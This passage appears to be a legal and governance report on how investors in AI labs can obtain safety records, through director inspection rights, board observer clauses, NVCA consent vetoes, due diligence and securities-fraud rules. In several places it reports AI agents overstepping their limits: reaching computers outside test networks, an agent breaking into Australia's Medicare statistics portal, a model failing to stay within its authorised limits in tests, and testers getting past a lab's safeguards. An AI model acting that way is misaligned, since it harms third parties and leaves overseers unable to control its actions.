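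The fund could reply that much of the story was already public. Anthropic had promised to release one lightly redacted transcript within a week, so it could clearly remove sensitive details. It was also discussing a review in which METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, would see all the transcripts. These are good arguments for sharing a redacted log voluntarily, but they are weaker legal arguments, because information can remain confidential after a company shows it to one chosen reviewer. The fund might get a redacted log entry if Anthropic wanted to keep it happy, but it probably couldn't force the company to hand over the full file.

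A conversation with an officer could be more productive, because the officer can answer a narrow question without naming a victim or handing over a document. The fund might ask:

- Had anyone read the April transcripts before July?
- Had an employee or anyone at Irregular warned that the test machines might have internet access?
- When did the directors find out?
- Had any of the three organisations threatened to sue?
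- Did anyone at Anthropic disagree with its published view that these were closer to operational failures than failures of alignment?

The last question is probably the fund's best chance of learning about internal disagreement over safety. The officer could still decline to answer, because the exception for confidential information covers conversations as well as documents. The company's lawyers would probably advise officers to say little beyond what is already public while the SEC is reviewing the company's share offering.

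If the officer did answer, the fund would have no document to check the answer against. The prospectus that Anthropic published on 26 October wouldn't help. In the first risk factor, which Mint quotes, the company warns that its models have behaved in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways", which is too general to show whether anyone had raised the alarm before July.

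## Board seats and board observers

Delaware law lets directors see nearly everything in a company's files, including the working files where most safety records start, because directors oversee the company and are legally accountable for how they do it. A director can therefore ask for the document behind an officer's answer, while an investor has to take the answer on trust. An investor who can choose a director gets closer to the safety records than one who relies on the inspection clause. A board observer hears much of the same discussion as a director but has a far weaker right to the papers.

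### What a director may inspect

Section 220(d) of the Delaware Code lets a director examine the company's books and records and "other corporate records". The last phrase gives directors access to records outside the closed list to which stockholders are limited. The transcripts of all 40 hacking exercises, the incident log and the researcher's email to the head of product are corporate records, whether or not the board saw them.

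The director's purpose for the inspection must be reasonably related to the position of director. A director who wants to know whether a model is safe to release should have little trouble meeting this test. If the company refuses, the director can ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's court for business disputes, to order the inspection, and the company must then prove that the purpose is improper. According to a ruling quoted by LexBlog, the company also can't require the director to sign a confidentiality agreement first, because directors already have a legal duty to keep the company's documents confidential. Stockholders usually do have to accept confidentiality terms.

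A director's request can still be too broad. In *Chammas v. NavLink* (2016), the court distinguished records that a director may inspect from those that a director may not. Morris James' *Court Of Chancery Explains Director Right To Information* concludes from the case that directors should avoid asking for "all communications", which might include routine daily exchanges. This matters most for records of disagreement, since they are often just emails. At a lab with thousands of staff, a director who asks for every message about safety will probably fail, but would have a much better chance asking for the messages between the researcher and the head of product about one release date.

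A director's right to inspect records also ends when the director leaves the board. Katten, a law firm, describes a case in which the court refused an inspection to a man who held no stock and was at most a former director. A director who plans to resign in protest over a safety decision should therefore ask for the records before leaving.

### Legal advice and hostile boards

Lawyers will probably write some of the most candid accounts of a serious incident. Attorney-client privilege lets the company withhold these accounts from an investor inspecting its records, but a director can often read them. Laster (2013), a Delaware judge, gives the leading explanation of directors' access in *Kalisman, et al. v. Friedman, et al*.

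Jason Kalisman was a director of Morgans Hotel Group and a founder of OTK Associates, its largest stockholder. In March 2013, the other directors worked on a deal with companies controlled by one of them, and the company's lawyer told Kalisman that no transaction was under consideration. On 29 March he received eleven documents, totaling nearly 400 pages, for a meeting the next day. The board approved the deal over his objection. Kalisman sued and asked for the legal advice the board had received.

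Laster ruled that the company couldn't use privilege to keep the earlier advice from him. All the directors are joint clients of the company's lawyers, so the majority can't show advice to some of them and hide it from another. He listed three limits on a director's access to privileged material:

- The director may have agreed in advance to see less. The courts haven't settled how much of this right a director can sign away.
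- The board may openly set up a special committee with its own lawyers. The committee can keep their advice from other directors, at least while its work continues.
- The director and the company may have become opponents, so that the director can no longer reasonably expect the board's lawyers to be acting for both of them.

For Kalisman, the cut-off was 30 March, when the other directors formed a committee without him and the dispute became open. Laster refused to set an earlier date because the other directors had misled Kalisman.

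Suppose an AI lab's board forms a committee to investigate how an agent reached a computer outside its test network. An investor's director who isn't on the committee might have to wait for the report from the committee's lawyers, or never get it. The director should still be able to read the original log entry, because these limits apply to legal advice, not to the underlying facts.

A company also can't refuse to give a director information simply because it fears a leak. Under Delaware law, its remedy is to sue the director afterwards for breaching a fiduciary duty, the legal duty to put the company's interests first. Concrete evidence that the director plans to misuse the information could change the outcome. Laster cites a case in which a stockholder wanted to sell its shares and had promised its director a payment that depended on the price. The court found that the director was seeking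 information for an improper purpose.

### When the director may tell the investor

When everyone understands that a director sits on the board as a stockholder's representative, the stockholder is generally also entitled to the information the director receives. Laster stated this rule in *Kalisman* but didn't have to apply it, because Kalisman had promised not to pass privileged material to OTK.

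Laster applied it ten years later, in *Hyde Park v. FairXchange*. Ira Weiss was a partner in a venture capital firm and managed two funds that owned preferred stock in FairXchange. The preferred stockholders together had a contractual right to choose a director, and they chose Weiss. They later removed him, and the company was sold. When the funds went to court over the value of their shares, the company tried to withhold legal advice from Weiss's time on the board. Laster ruled for the funds. Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Court Rules Director and Funds He Represented Were Joint Clients* (2023) quotes him as noting that Delaware law had recognised since 1992 an "implicit expectation" that a director chosen by an investor can share information with that investor. Weiss also couldn't keep what he knew as a director separate from what he knew as a fund manager.

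The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Icahn Partners LP et al. v. Francis deSouza et al* (2024) shows where this reasoning stops. Funds run by the investor Carl Icahn nominated Andrew Teno, who worked for another Icahn company, to the board of Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines. Teno won his election and gave the funds privileged documents, which they used to sue Illumina's directors. The judge recognised two situations in which a director may generally share such information:

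- The stockholder put the director on the board through a contractual right or its own voting power.
- The director controls the stockholder or owes it fiduciary duties, as a fund's manager does.

Neither applied to Teno, because the funds owned less than 2% of Illumina and had no right to a seat, and Teno was only an employee of a related company. He had also agreed to a code of conduct that barred him from sharing confidential information. The judge removed the privileged material from the lawsuit. Delaware's Supreme Court declined to hear an early appeal in April 2024, according to *The Limits on Sharing Confidential Information with Activists*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance.

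An investor in an AI lab therefore needs more than a friendly director. A fund with a written right to a board seat is in a strong position, especially if it gives the seat to the person who manages its money. A fund that is one of thirty investors voting for a shared seat is in a weaker position, unless its own manager is elected. It is less clear whether a confidentiality code like Illumina's would stop a director from sharing information with an investor that had a contractual right to choose that director. Investors can reduce this doubt by including a contract term that allows their director to share information with them.

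Even then, the court noted, permission to share information with the investor doesn't extend to anyone else, and the law will treat the investor as an insider when it trades the shares. If a director told a fund about an undisclosed break-in by a listed lab's agent, the fund might have to stop trading the lab's shares until the break-in became public.

### The observer clause

Section 3.3 of the template investors' rights agreement lets a named investor have a board observer for as long as the investor holds an agreed number of preferred shares. The company must invite the observer to all board meetings and supply the notices, minutes and other materials that it gives the directors. An optional phrase requires the company to do so promptly. The observer must keep all this information confidential.

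NVCA's observer clause covers only the board of directors and doesn't mention its committees. If a safety committee reads a 200-page report and its chair summarizes it for the full board in five minutes, the observer hears only the summary. The observer has no clear right to the report unless the company also sends it to the full board. At labs that handle safety in committees, this gap could matter more than any of the clause's stated exceptions.

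Those exceptions are wide enough already. The company may withhold papers, or ask the observer to leave the room, if access would be reasonably likely to do any of the following:

- harm attorney-client privilege
- disclose trade secrets or "highly confidential information"
- create a competitive harm or disadvantage

The company may also exclude the observer from any part of a meeting that deals only with a subject on which the observer or the investor may have a conflict of interest. Another optional phrase lets the company exclude competitors altogether.

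A lab could fairly easily justify withholding an unreleased model's test results under these terms. The results show what the lab will be able to sell in three months and where the model is weak, and a competitor would like to know both. An account of an old incident is harder to withhold, particularly if the lab has fixed the fault, because the lab would have to argue that the account is highly confidential and not merely embarrassing. A discussion of whether to delay a release falls in between, because it reveals the timetable as well as the argument.

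If the investor is a cloud provider that will earn more when the lab releases a model sooner, the lab could also invoke the conflict exception by arguing that the investor has a conflict over any delay. A footnote in the template suggests considering further limits for observers from this kind of investor, which lawyers call a strategic investor.

An observer isn't a director and can't use Section 220(d) or claim to be a joint client of the company's lawyers. The practical differences look like this:

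| Person | Working files | Legal advice to the board | When access ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director | Yes, for a purpose related to the role | Usually, subject to Laster's three limits | On leaving the board |
| Investor with a right to choose the director | Whatever the director obtains and may share | Generally the same as the director | No new material after the director leaves |
| Observer under the template | Only what the company gives the full board | The company may withhold it | Just before a listing, or when the investor holds too few shares |

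### Who has sat on the labs' boards

OpenAI's best-known observer came from Microsoft, then its largest investor. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, Microsoft learned of it only shortly before the public did. Altman soon returned, and on 29 November OpenAI announced that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on a new board. Microsoft gave up the position in July 2024, while competition regulators were examining its relationship with OpenAI. OpenAI then said it would hold regular meetings with its main partners and investors instead. The company decides what to present at such meetings, whereas an observer with terms like the template's receives the same papers as the directors.

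Investors have no board seat of their own at OpenAI. Under the restructuring completed on 28 October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints all the directors of the company that runs the business. Microsoft held about 27% of that company at the time and could not appoint any of them.

In 2023 Anthropic created a board seat for a director elected by the investors in its Series C and later rounds. Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital, the venture firm that led the Series C round, joined the board that year. If she also managed the Spark fund that owned the shares, the fund was in a similar position to Weiss's funds, and she could probably share what she learned with it. An investor that had only voted in the same election would have had a much weaker claim to that information.

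Most of Anthropic's board answers to the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust rather than to its investors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company set up the trust because it didn't think being a public benefit corporation was enough by itself. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) calls the trust the company's main innovation. The trust appointed Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings to the board in May 2025, according to Advanced Television's *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025).

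Under the October 2026 prospectus, the trust can also remove the directors it elects, but it can't directly dismiss the chief executive (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*). The co-founders' 50.1% of the vote also applies to elections for the remaining seats, so other stockholders can't fill one against the founders' wishes.

Under the reasoning in the Icahn case, directors the trust elects can probably tell the trustees what they learn, because the trust puts them on the board by its own vote. But the trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, so directors could properly share safety information with them without it reaching any investor.

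Less is public about xAI. The Nevada filing that created it in March 2023 named Elon Musk as its only director. Since the merger, SpaceX's directors have had overall responsibility for xAI's safety work. SpaceX's listing concentrated power in Musk, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* notes. He has enough votes to decide any ordinary election of directors. SpaceX's directors would have to rely on Texas law, not Section 220(d), to inspect its records.

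### What the labs' policies send to directors

Directors can ask for a record only if they suspect it exists, so the papers a lab sends its board without being asked are important. For an observer, they may be the only papers available.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company assesses and limits the risks of its models. The version that took effect in October 2024 required a Capability Report, which explained whether a new model was close to a dangerous level of ability. If the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decided to release the model, they first had to send the board and the trust their decision, the report, and the feedback from staff and any outside experts. A researcher's argument in that feedback for a month's delay should therefore have reached the directors in close to its original form.

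Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes, though the public versions can leave out sensitive details. A director could use Section 220(d) to ask for the full version and the staff comments on it. How much the other directors learn may depend on the board's safety and risk committee. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article carried by The Standard in October 2026, lists the committee's members as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

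OpenAI's equivalent is the Safety and Security Committee, which became an independent board committee in September 2024, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Executives brief it on the safety evaluations for major releases, and it can delay a release until they address its concerns. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, to let the committee review management's decisions and demand reports. However, a briefing is a summary, and the policy didn't require executives to attach emails from people who disagreed.

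After the 2025 restructuring, OpenAI's safety committee belonged to the Foundation. Kolter, a safety specialist, sat on the Foundation's board but not on the operating company's, where he had the right to observe meetings and receive safety information. These are roughly the rights an investor might want from an observer seat. The arrangement makes the committee's papers harder for investors to obtain. If only the Foundation holds a document, a director of the operating company might not be able to demand it under Section 220(d), and the Foundation has no stockholders who could seek it.

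### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, mainly because the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do in internal tests. Investors who read the news didn't learn whether anyone at OpenAI had argued for keeping the October date, how many people had wanted to drop it, or how bad the results had to be before management agreed.

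No investor had a director at OpenAI who could find out about the change of plan. If a large fund had had an observer on the operating company's board under the template's terms, the observer would ordinarily have received any paper on the change that went to the directors, perhaps some days before the press report. The observer might have learned from it that the model had failed a test and that management recommended waiting, but probably not who had disagreed.

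OpenAI could have withheld even that paper from the observer. A competitor that knew in mid-September that OpenAI would have no new model in October could have changed its release date or prices, which would fairly clearly have put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage. If management had settled the matter with the Safety and Security Committee alone, there might not have been a board paper.

A director chosen by the fund could have gone further and, after hearing that the release was off, asked for the test report, the written recommendations to management, and the emails in which named executives discussed the October date. A director has an obvious reason to want these, since the board must judge whether management would make the same choice next time if the results were closer or a competitor had just released a better model. OpenAI could have withheld its lawyers' advice if one of Laster's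 limits applied, but it would have struggled to show that the request had an improper purpose.

The director could then probably have told the fund what the emails said. If the argument happened in a meeting and nobody wrote it down, the director would have had to ask the people who were there.

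## Investor consent rights over company decisions

An investor with no director or observer on the board may still have a say in some company decisions through the charter's protective provisions, which require investors' consent. These veto rights don't entitle investors to documents, but a company that needs their consent has to tell them what it wants to do, and they can ask questions before they answer.

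### What needs the preferred stockholders' consent

The September 2023 edition of NVCA's template charter lists ten kinds of action that require the consent of holders of a majority of the preferred stock, or another percentage that the parties choose. The table shows how each action might come up at an AI lab.

| Action that needs consent | How it might come up at a lab |
|---|---|
| Selling, merging or closing the company | A technology company buys the lab, or takes an exclusive licence to nearly everything it owns |
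| Changing the charter or bylaws | The lab rewrites the public benefit in its charter |
| Issuing new stock, with an optional exception for shares that rank below the existing preferred stock | The lab raises money to train its next model |
| Changing the number of shares the company may issue | The same financing round |
| Issuing cryptocurrency or other digital tokens (optional) | Unlikely |
| Paying dividends or buying back shares, with some exceptions | The lab buys shares from current staff |
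| Creating or enlarging a stock plan for staff (optional) | The lab competes for researchers |
| Borrowing above a limit, or pledging assets | The lab borrows to build data centres |
| Owning part of a subsidiary, or selling one | The lab sets up a joint venture with a chip maker |
| Changing the size of the board (optional) | The lab adds a director who knows about safety |

None of the ten consent rights covers training, testing or releasing a model. A lab with enough cash could train a model, skip half the tests and release it against its researchers' advice without asking preferred stockholders for consent.

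The October 2025 revision may have changed details of the list of vetoes. Foley & Lardner's account of it mentions no change to them, but covers only selected topics. In December 2025, the law firm Nixon Peabody still gave mergers, charter amendments, new shares and board changes as the main examples.

The item on tokens shows that investors can get a veto over a particular technology when it worries them enough. Fox Rothschild lists the item among the changes in an earlier update of the templates. Investors in a lab could negotiate a similar veto over releasing a model that had failed a safety test, but they would have to draft the clause themselves.

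A veto gives an investor leverage only if the company can't ignore it. In a 2010 case that NVCA's notes describe, a company issued debt in breach of its preferred stockholders' veto, and the court left the debt in place because the investor could claim money instead. NVCA's template therefore offers wording that makes any such act void from the start. Business Law Today describes how another company, Juniper, got around the veto of one of its investors, the venture firm Benchmark, by merging a subsidiary into itself and using the merger to turn Benchmark's shares into a lower-ranking class. The template now covers changes that a company makes through a merger.

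### What needs an investor-chosen director's approval

Earlier editions of the template investors' rights agreement also had a list of decisions that needed approval from directors chosen by investors. These decisions typically included entering a new line of business and selling important technology. The October 2025 edition has no such list. It separately lists policies that the company might have to adopt, including a code of conduct and a cybersecurity policy, but none deals with the safety of AI models.

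The 2023 charter still gives these directors a role, mostly as a substitute for a stockholder vote. If the parties choose the optional wording, the company can do the following without asking the preferred stockholders, provided that the board approves and the directors they chose are part of that approval:

- issue digital tokens
- create or enlarge a stock plan for staff
- borrow above the limit
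- pay dividends or buy back shares

The parties can also require one of these directors to agree on the value of any non-cash payment when someone buys the company.

Nothing on this list covers training, testing or release. The former item on new lines of business came closest. A lab that had sold only chatbots might have needed approval to start selling a system that runs chemistry experiments, but probably not to release a more capable chatbot.

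Some companies may still have the old list in their contracts. According to an article on JD Supra, a contract that gives some directors a veto is open to challenge unless the charter authorises it, and NVCA added such an authorisation to its charter in February 2018. The 2021 charter of the software company UiPath, which CapEdge reproduces, refers to "Preferred Director Approval Matters" in its investors' rights agreement.

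Vetoes that appear only in a contract became riskier in February 2024, when Delaware's Court of Chancery ruled on an agreement between the investment bank Moelis and a major stockholder. According to Baker Donelson's *NVCA Revises Model Forms Post-Moelis Ruling*, the court struck down terms requiring the stockholder's advance approval because they stopped the board from using its own judgment. Delaware amended its law later that year to allow such agreements if the company gets something in return, as Morgan Lewis' *What's New in the NVCA Model Legal Documents and What's Next* (2024) explains.

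One of NVCA's responses to the ruling was an optional charter clause that could help investors learn more about safety than any of the vetoes would. As Baker Donelson describes it, the clause lets any director chosen by the preferred stockholders join any board committee. The main exception is a committee that deals only with a matter on which the director has a conflict of interest. At a lab with a safety committee, a director who joined it could read its papers as they arrived instead of requesting them later.

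Investors may prefer to hold their own veto even if they have a director on the board. A director must act for the company and all its stockholders, even when an investor chose that director (Bennett, Dorsey and colleagues, 2025, *Venture Capital 2025*). According to NVCA's notes, stockholders can generally use their consent rights in their own economic interest. A fund can therefore refuse consent simply because a deal is bad for the fund, while its director can't vote against the deal for that reason alone.

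### How a veto produces information

Suppose a lab wants to borrow $5 billion, its charter requires the consent of preferred stockholders for borrowing above $1 billion, and one fund holds enough preferred stock to block that consent. The lab has to tell the fund about the loan, and the fund can refuse to sign until it sees the latest test results for the model that the loan will pay for. If the lab won't share them, it doesn't get the loan.

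A fund whose consent the lab is seeking can ask for much more than the inspection clause would give it. The clause's exceptions for trade secrets and confidential information don't limit what the fund may ask for in return for its consent, so it could request the full incident log or the emails about a delayed release. What it gets depends on how badly the lab needs the money and how many other investors could consent in its place.

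A lab may ask investors for consent late in a deal. According to NVCA's notes, the company needs consent only before it carries out the action, so the board can approve the deal first. By the time investors hear about it, the lab may have spent months negotiating and may want an answer within days.

Under Delaware law, directors also have a duty to disclose all material facts within the board's control when they ask stockholders to vote. A fact is material if a reasonable stockholder would probably consider it important in deciding how to vote. The duty applies to written consents as well as meetings, and a stockholder doesn't need a contract to rely on it.

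A stockholder can ask a court to delay a vote until the directors correct what they have told stockholders. In the Delaware case *Salama v. Simon* (2024), a stockholder tried to delay a meeting until the company changed its statement of how many votes an amendment needed. The court agreed with the directors' reading of the voting rule and ruled for them.

The board's duty to disclose covers only the matter stockholders are voting on. For example, a board that wants consent to enlarge its staff stock plan doesn't have to report everything that went wrong in testing that year. The duty is to disclose facts, and doesn't require handing over the underlying documents, so an accurate paragraph about a failed test can be enough.

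The October 2025 NVCA agreement includes an optional clause that gives investors more information when someone wants to buy the company. The company must share the draft deal documents with the investors and their lawyer from the start. Those drafts often list known problems that the seller must disclose to the buyer. At an AI lab, the list could well include a serious incident that investors had not heard about.

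### A vote on senior shares after a failed test

In a hypothetical case, a lab's preferred stockholders have invested $20 billion. On 1 March, an agent running on the lab's new model leaves the test network and copies files from a customer's server. The lab had planned to release the model in June and expected it to bring in a third of next year's revenue. On 1 April, the lab asks for consent to sell $10 billion of senior preferred stock, whose buyers would get their money back before the existing investors.

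Creating a new series of preferred stock usually requires a charter amendment. According to Startup Company Lawyer's *What stockholder approval is necessary to complete a venture financing* (2007), Delaware requires approval of the amendment by a majority of all the voting stock, plus a majority of each class that has the right to vote separately. The protective provisions also require consent from the preferred stockholders, which in this example means a majority.

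The existing investors could lose a lot of money by agreeing to rank behind the new ones. If someone later bought the lab for $15 billion, the new investors would take $10 billion and the existing investors would share $5 billion, instead of the $10 billion they would get if both groups ranked equally. The existing investors therefore need to know how likely a sale at such a low price is and how badly the lab needs the new money. The failed test is material if it affects either.

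| Fact | Material to the vote? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The release will slip from June to December | Yes | It lowers expected revenue and leaves the lab needing cash sooner |
| The customer is threatening to sue for $3 billion | Yes | The lab could lose nearly a third of the new money |
| The new investors demanded senior shares because of the failed test | Probably | It shows how well-informed buyers judge the risk |
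| The safety team doubts that it can fix the fault by December | Probably | The revenue forecast depends on the fix |
| The transcripts of the failed test | Probably not | An accurate summary tells voters what they need |
| Emails about whether to delay a different model last year | No | They concern a decision that has little to do with this one |

The stockholders would learn that the test had failed and what it might cost. They might also learn of the safety team's doubts, though probably not who raised them or what management replied. If engineers had fixed the fault in a week, the customer had no complaint, and the June date had not changed, the board could reasonably leave out the episode.

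A fund that paid $400 million for 2% of the preferred stock would get $100 million in the $15 billion sale if it ranked behind the new investors and $200 million if it ranked equally with them. It would have good reason to ask about the test, but it couldn't block the vote.

A small investor might not hear about a vote until after the decision. If four large funds hold 55% of the preferred stock, the lab can collect only their signatures. Delaware law requires prompt notice to stockholders who didn't sign a written consent, but the notice can come after the decision.

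If the fund does hear in time, it has a few options:

- It can ask the lab for the test report. The lab may answer to keep the fund's goodwill, but it doesn't need the fund's signature.
- It can look for allies. If one of the four large funds holds 10% and hesitates, the lab has only 45% and needs smaller investors to make up the difference. Three funds with 2% each would be enough, so their questions suddenly matter.
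- It can sue over a missing material fact, however few shares it owns. But it must first suspect that something is missing, which is hard if nobody outside the lab knows about the test.
- If it is a major investor, it can use its right to buy part of the new round and so own some senior shares itself. A majority of the major investors' shares is enough to waive this right for everyone.

A fund with a small stake would have more influence if its own series of preferred stock had a separate veto. Built In's *Founders’ Cheatsheet* explains that companies sometimes divide protective provisions among series of preferred stock as they raise more money. A fund with 2% of all the preferred stock might hold 40% of one small series, and the lab would find the fund much harder to ignore in that series' vote.

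### Vetoes as leverage over safety

The best argument for relying on these rights is that AI labs need a lot of money. A lab that keeps selling shares and borrowing for data centres may need its investors' consent several times a year, while a company that raises one round every three years rarely needs it. Each request gives investors a chance to ask about the latest tests. If managers expect those questions, they may prepare better answers, and perhaps run better tests, before they ask for money.

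In practice, investors vote on new financing as a group, and most will usually want it to go through because it protects their existing investment. A fund that blocks the financing over a safety question could cause the loss it wants to avoid. Some investors may also want the model released sooner, and they can use a veto to press for that as easily as for more testing.

Investors also often give up rights to get a deal done. NVCA notes that they frequently waive their right to buy a fixed share of a new round and negotiate the allocation instead, although the right still strengthens their bargaining position. Investors may treat protective provisions similarly, signing the consent with the other closing papers and asking few questions.

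A well-funded lab rarely needs any particular investor. A fund that put $500 million into OpenAI's $122 billion of funding in 2026 would have supplied about 0.4% of the money. If that fund had insisted on reading an incident log, OpenAI could easily have replaced it. Investors are harder to replace when money is scarce.

Vetoes are therefore most useful when a few large holders can block a deal together and the lab needs money shortly after something has gone wrong. They are of little use while a lab has plenty of cash, which is also when it can most easily afford to train and release a new model without asking anyone. They usually end when a company lists, because preferred stock normally converts into common stock then.

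## Disclosure when an investor buys shares

An investor usually has the most bargaining power just before it pays. A stockholder who blocks a new round to get answers may damage an investment it already has, while a new buyer can keep its money. According to NVCA's *Series A Preferred Stock Purchase Agreement*, the template contract of sale, the parties usually sign on the day the buyer pays, so any of them can back out until then.

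### Questions before signing

Lawyers call the buyer's investigation due diligence. The buyer typically sends a list of requests, the company puts documents in a data room (a private website for the buyer's staff and advisers), and executives answer further questions in meetings. A buyer could ask an AI lab for its latest test scores, a year of incident logs and the emails about a delayed release. The lab can refuse, and the buyer can then decide not to invest.

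Under the template, a buyer has a good reason to put its questions in writing. In an optional version of the disclosure clause, the company states that it has provided all the reasonably available information that the buyers requested to decide whether to invest. If a buyer asks for the report on a failed test and doesn't get it, the company can't safely sign that statement without noting the refusal. The clause doesn't help a buyer who never asked about tests. The buyer also confirms in writing that it had the chance to discuss the business with management, but this doesn't reduce its right to rely on the company's statements.

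Standard checklists won't necessarily cover model testing. In response to the October 2025 changes in the templates, Foley & Lardner advises investors to add questions on foreign ownership, types of data, government customers and the location of a company's computers. Model testing isn't on that list, so an investor in a lab would have to write those questions itself. Nixon Peabody says venture financing moves fast and extensive diligence may not occur, so investors use the company's disclosure schedule as a key way to find risks.

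### Representations and the disclosure schedule

The disclosure schedule is a list of exceptions to the company's representations. For example, under the template, the company states that nobody is suing it or, as far as it knows, threatening to. If a customer has threatened to sue, the company must list the threat in the schedule to make the statement true. Once the threat is listed, the buyer can't later complain that the company hid it. According to NVCA's notes, the main purpose of the representations is full disclosure to investors.

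The clauses discussed here come from the template's 2023 edition. Foley & Lardner reports that the October 2025 revision added statements on national security and data security, and mentions no change to the older clauses on lawsuits, legal compliance or intellectual property. In the new data security statement, the company confirms that it isn't, for instance, controlled by China or Russia. The statement wouldn't reveal a break-in by a lab's agent.

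Applied to an AI lab, the clauses might work like this:

| Subject of the clause | Probably in the schedule | Could stay out |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits and investigations | A customer's written threat to sue over a deleted database | A similar incident that the victim hasn't noticed |
| Legal compliance | A known breach of US law that seriously harms the business | A breach of the lab's own safety policy |
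| Major contracts | A broken promise to a large customer to test every model before release | The same promise, made only in a blog post |
| Trade secrets | The theft of the lab's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | An agent's theft of another company's files |
| Personal data | A leak of customers' medical details from the lab's servers | An agent's access to a website with no personal data |
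| Senior staff | The recent resignation of a safety chief who reports to the chief executive | The reason for it, or a junior researcher's resignation |

Several of these statements cover only what the company knows. The template defines this as what the company's officers know after a reasonable investigation, plus what they would learn by doing their jobs properly. Officers include anyone who reports directly to the board or the chief executive. A researcher's warning that reached the head of safety would therefore often count as the company's knowledge, but one that stopped with a team leader might not, unless a reasonable investigation would have found it.

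Some clauses also apply only to a "material adverse effect", meaning serious harm to the company's business, assets or finances. This threshold is high for a very large lab. A $3 billion claim, for example, would be about 0.3% of Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in May 2026. The clause on lawsuits is stricter because it covers any claim against the company, however small. According to NVCA's notes, though, companies raising later rounds more often negotiate limits based on size.

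The optional clause on generative AI covers a company's use of AI tools, so it is less relevant to labs than it sounds. The company states that it follows the tools' licence terms, doesn't type secrets into tools that train on them, and hasn't used the tools in ways it believes would weaken its ownership of important work. Day Pitney's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Representations and Warranties Emerge in Venture Financing Transactions* (2024) traces the clause to investors' worries about leaks, intellectual property and future laws. Read literally, the clause would cover a lab's own chatbot, so a lab that trains on its staff's confidential conversations with the chatbot might have to disclose that. But the clause wouldn't require the lab to disclose that a new model scored 12 out of 40 on a hacking test.

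Takeover contracts also increasingly include statements about a company's use of AI and the related risks, according to a white paper by the law firm Wachtell quoted in *Acquisition Agreements* (2025), a post on the DealLawyers.com blog. One such statement requires the company to identify where it uses AI in its operations.

An optional clause for drug companies is a better template for safety testing. In it, the company states that it runs its trials to accepted scientific standards and that the results it has given investors are accurate and complete in all material respects. Investors could adapt this clause to tests of AI models. However, the statement about results covers only those the company hands over, so a lab could comply with it by handing over none.

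Two less obvious clauses could help a buyer more than the one on AI. In the first, the company states that the minute books it has shown to buyers contain the minutes of every directors' meeting since it was founded. A buyer could read years of minutes before owning a share, including any mention of a disputed release date. A lab that didn't want this would have to change the clause or list an exception. The second requires the company to disclose other investors' observer rights and side letters, so a new buyer could learn whether another investor had already secured access to safety records.

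### The Medicare breach in a disclosure schedule

OpenAI was still trying to complete a private round in December 2026. By then, it was public that its agent had broken into Australia's Medicare statistics portal in June. If OpenAI had used the template's clauses, it would probably have had to list the breach under only one of them, the clause on lawsuits and investigations, because an Australian taskforce was considering whether anyone had committed a crime.

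The other clauses fit the incident badly. The compliance clause covers "federal or state" law, which in an American contract presumably excludes Australian law. The data privacy clause covers laws in all relevant countries but concerns personal information, and OpenAI said it had no evidence that the agent had opened patient records. The trade secrets clause protects OpenAI's secrets, but these files belonged to the Australian government.

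A buyer might therefore have received a few lines naming the investigation, without a transcript or an explanation of how the agent got in. A buyer who closed on 1 September, after OpenAI discovered the breach but before it told Australia, might have received nothing.

The failed tests of GPT-6.1 Astra, the model whose October release OpenAI shelved, don't clearly fall under any of these headings. They could still have mattered if OpenAI had given buyers a business plan that assumed an October release. Under the template, the company states that it prepared the plan in good faith, and that statement would be hard to defend if its executives already expected to miss the date.

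### False statements, half-truths and silence

Rule 10b-5, the SEC's main antifraud rule, protects buyers whatever their contract says about safety. It applies to the sale of any security, including a private company's stock. It bans false statements of material fact and half-truths, which are statements that mislead because they omit a material fact.

Silence alone generally doesn't break the part of the rule that covers these statements. The US Supreme Court confirmed this unanimously in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024). Macquarie owned terminals that stored high-sulphur fuel oil, and a coming international limit on sulphur in shipping fuel threatened demand for it. Moab, an investor, argued that Macquarie committed fraud by leaving this risk out of reports in which SEC rules required it. The Court held that omitting even a legally required disclosure doesn't support a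 claim under this part of the rule unless the omission makes something the company did say misleading. It compared silence to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them he had dessert.

Suppose a lab sells shares in April. In January its safeguards stopped all 20 attempts by outside testers to get help with hacking, but in March the testers got past them in 9 of 20 attempts. What the lab tells buyers makes a large difference:

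| The lab's statement in April | Likely position under Rule 10b-5 |
|---|---|
| Nothing about safeguards | Generally no claim |
| Its safeguards are strong | Open to argument |
| Its safeguards stopped every attempt in January | Probably a half-truth, because it leaves out March |
| No tester has ever got past its safeguards | A false statement |

The claim that the safeguards are strong is the hardest case. Courts often dismiss general praise as sales talk that no sensible investor would rely on. But in a 2015 case under a different securities law, the Supreme Court held that an opinion can mislead if the speaker leaves out facts that undercut its basis. Lower courts have since applied that reasoning to Rule 10b-5. The buyer would have a much better case if the buyer had asked whether anyone had got past the safeguards and the lab had replied only that they were strong. A precise question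 makes it harder for the lab to stay silent or answer vaguely.

The buyer would still have to prove that the March result was material, that the lab meant to mislead or (in most courts) was reckless, that the buyer relied on the statement, and that the hidden fact caused its loss. If the buyer paid $500 each for a million shares, and the lab sells shares at $400 in its next round, after the March result comes out, the buyer has lost $100 million on paper. But if share prices at similar companies fell by 15% over the same period, about $75 million of that loss may have nothing to do with the safeguards.

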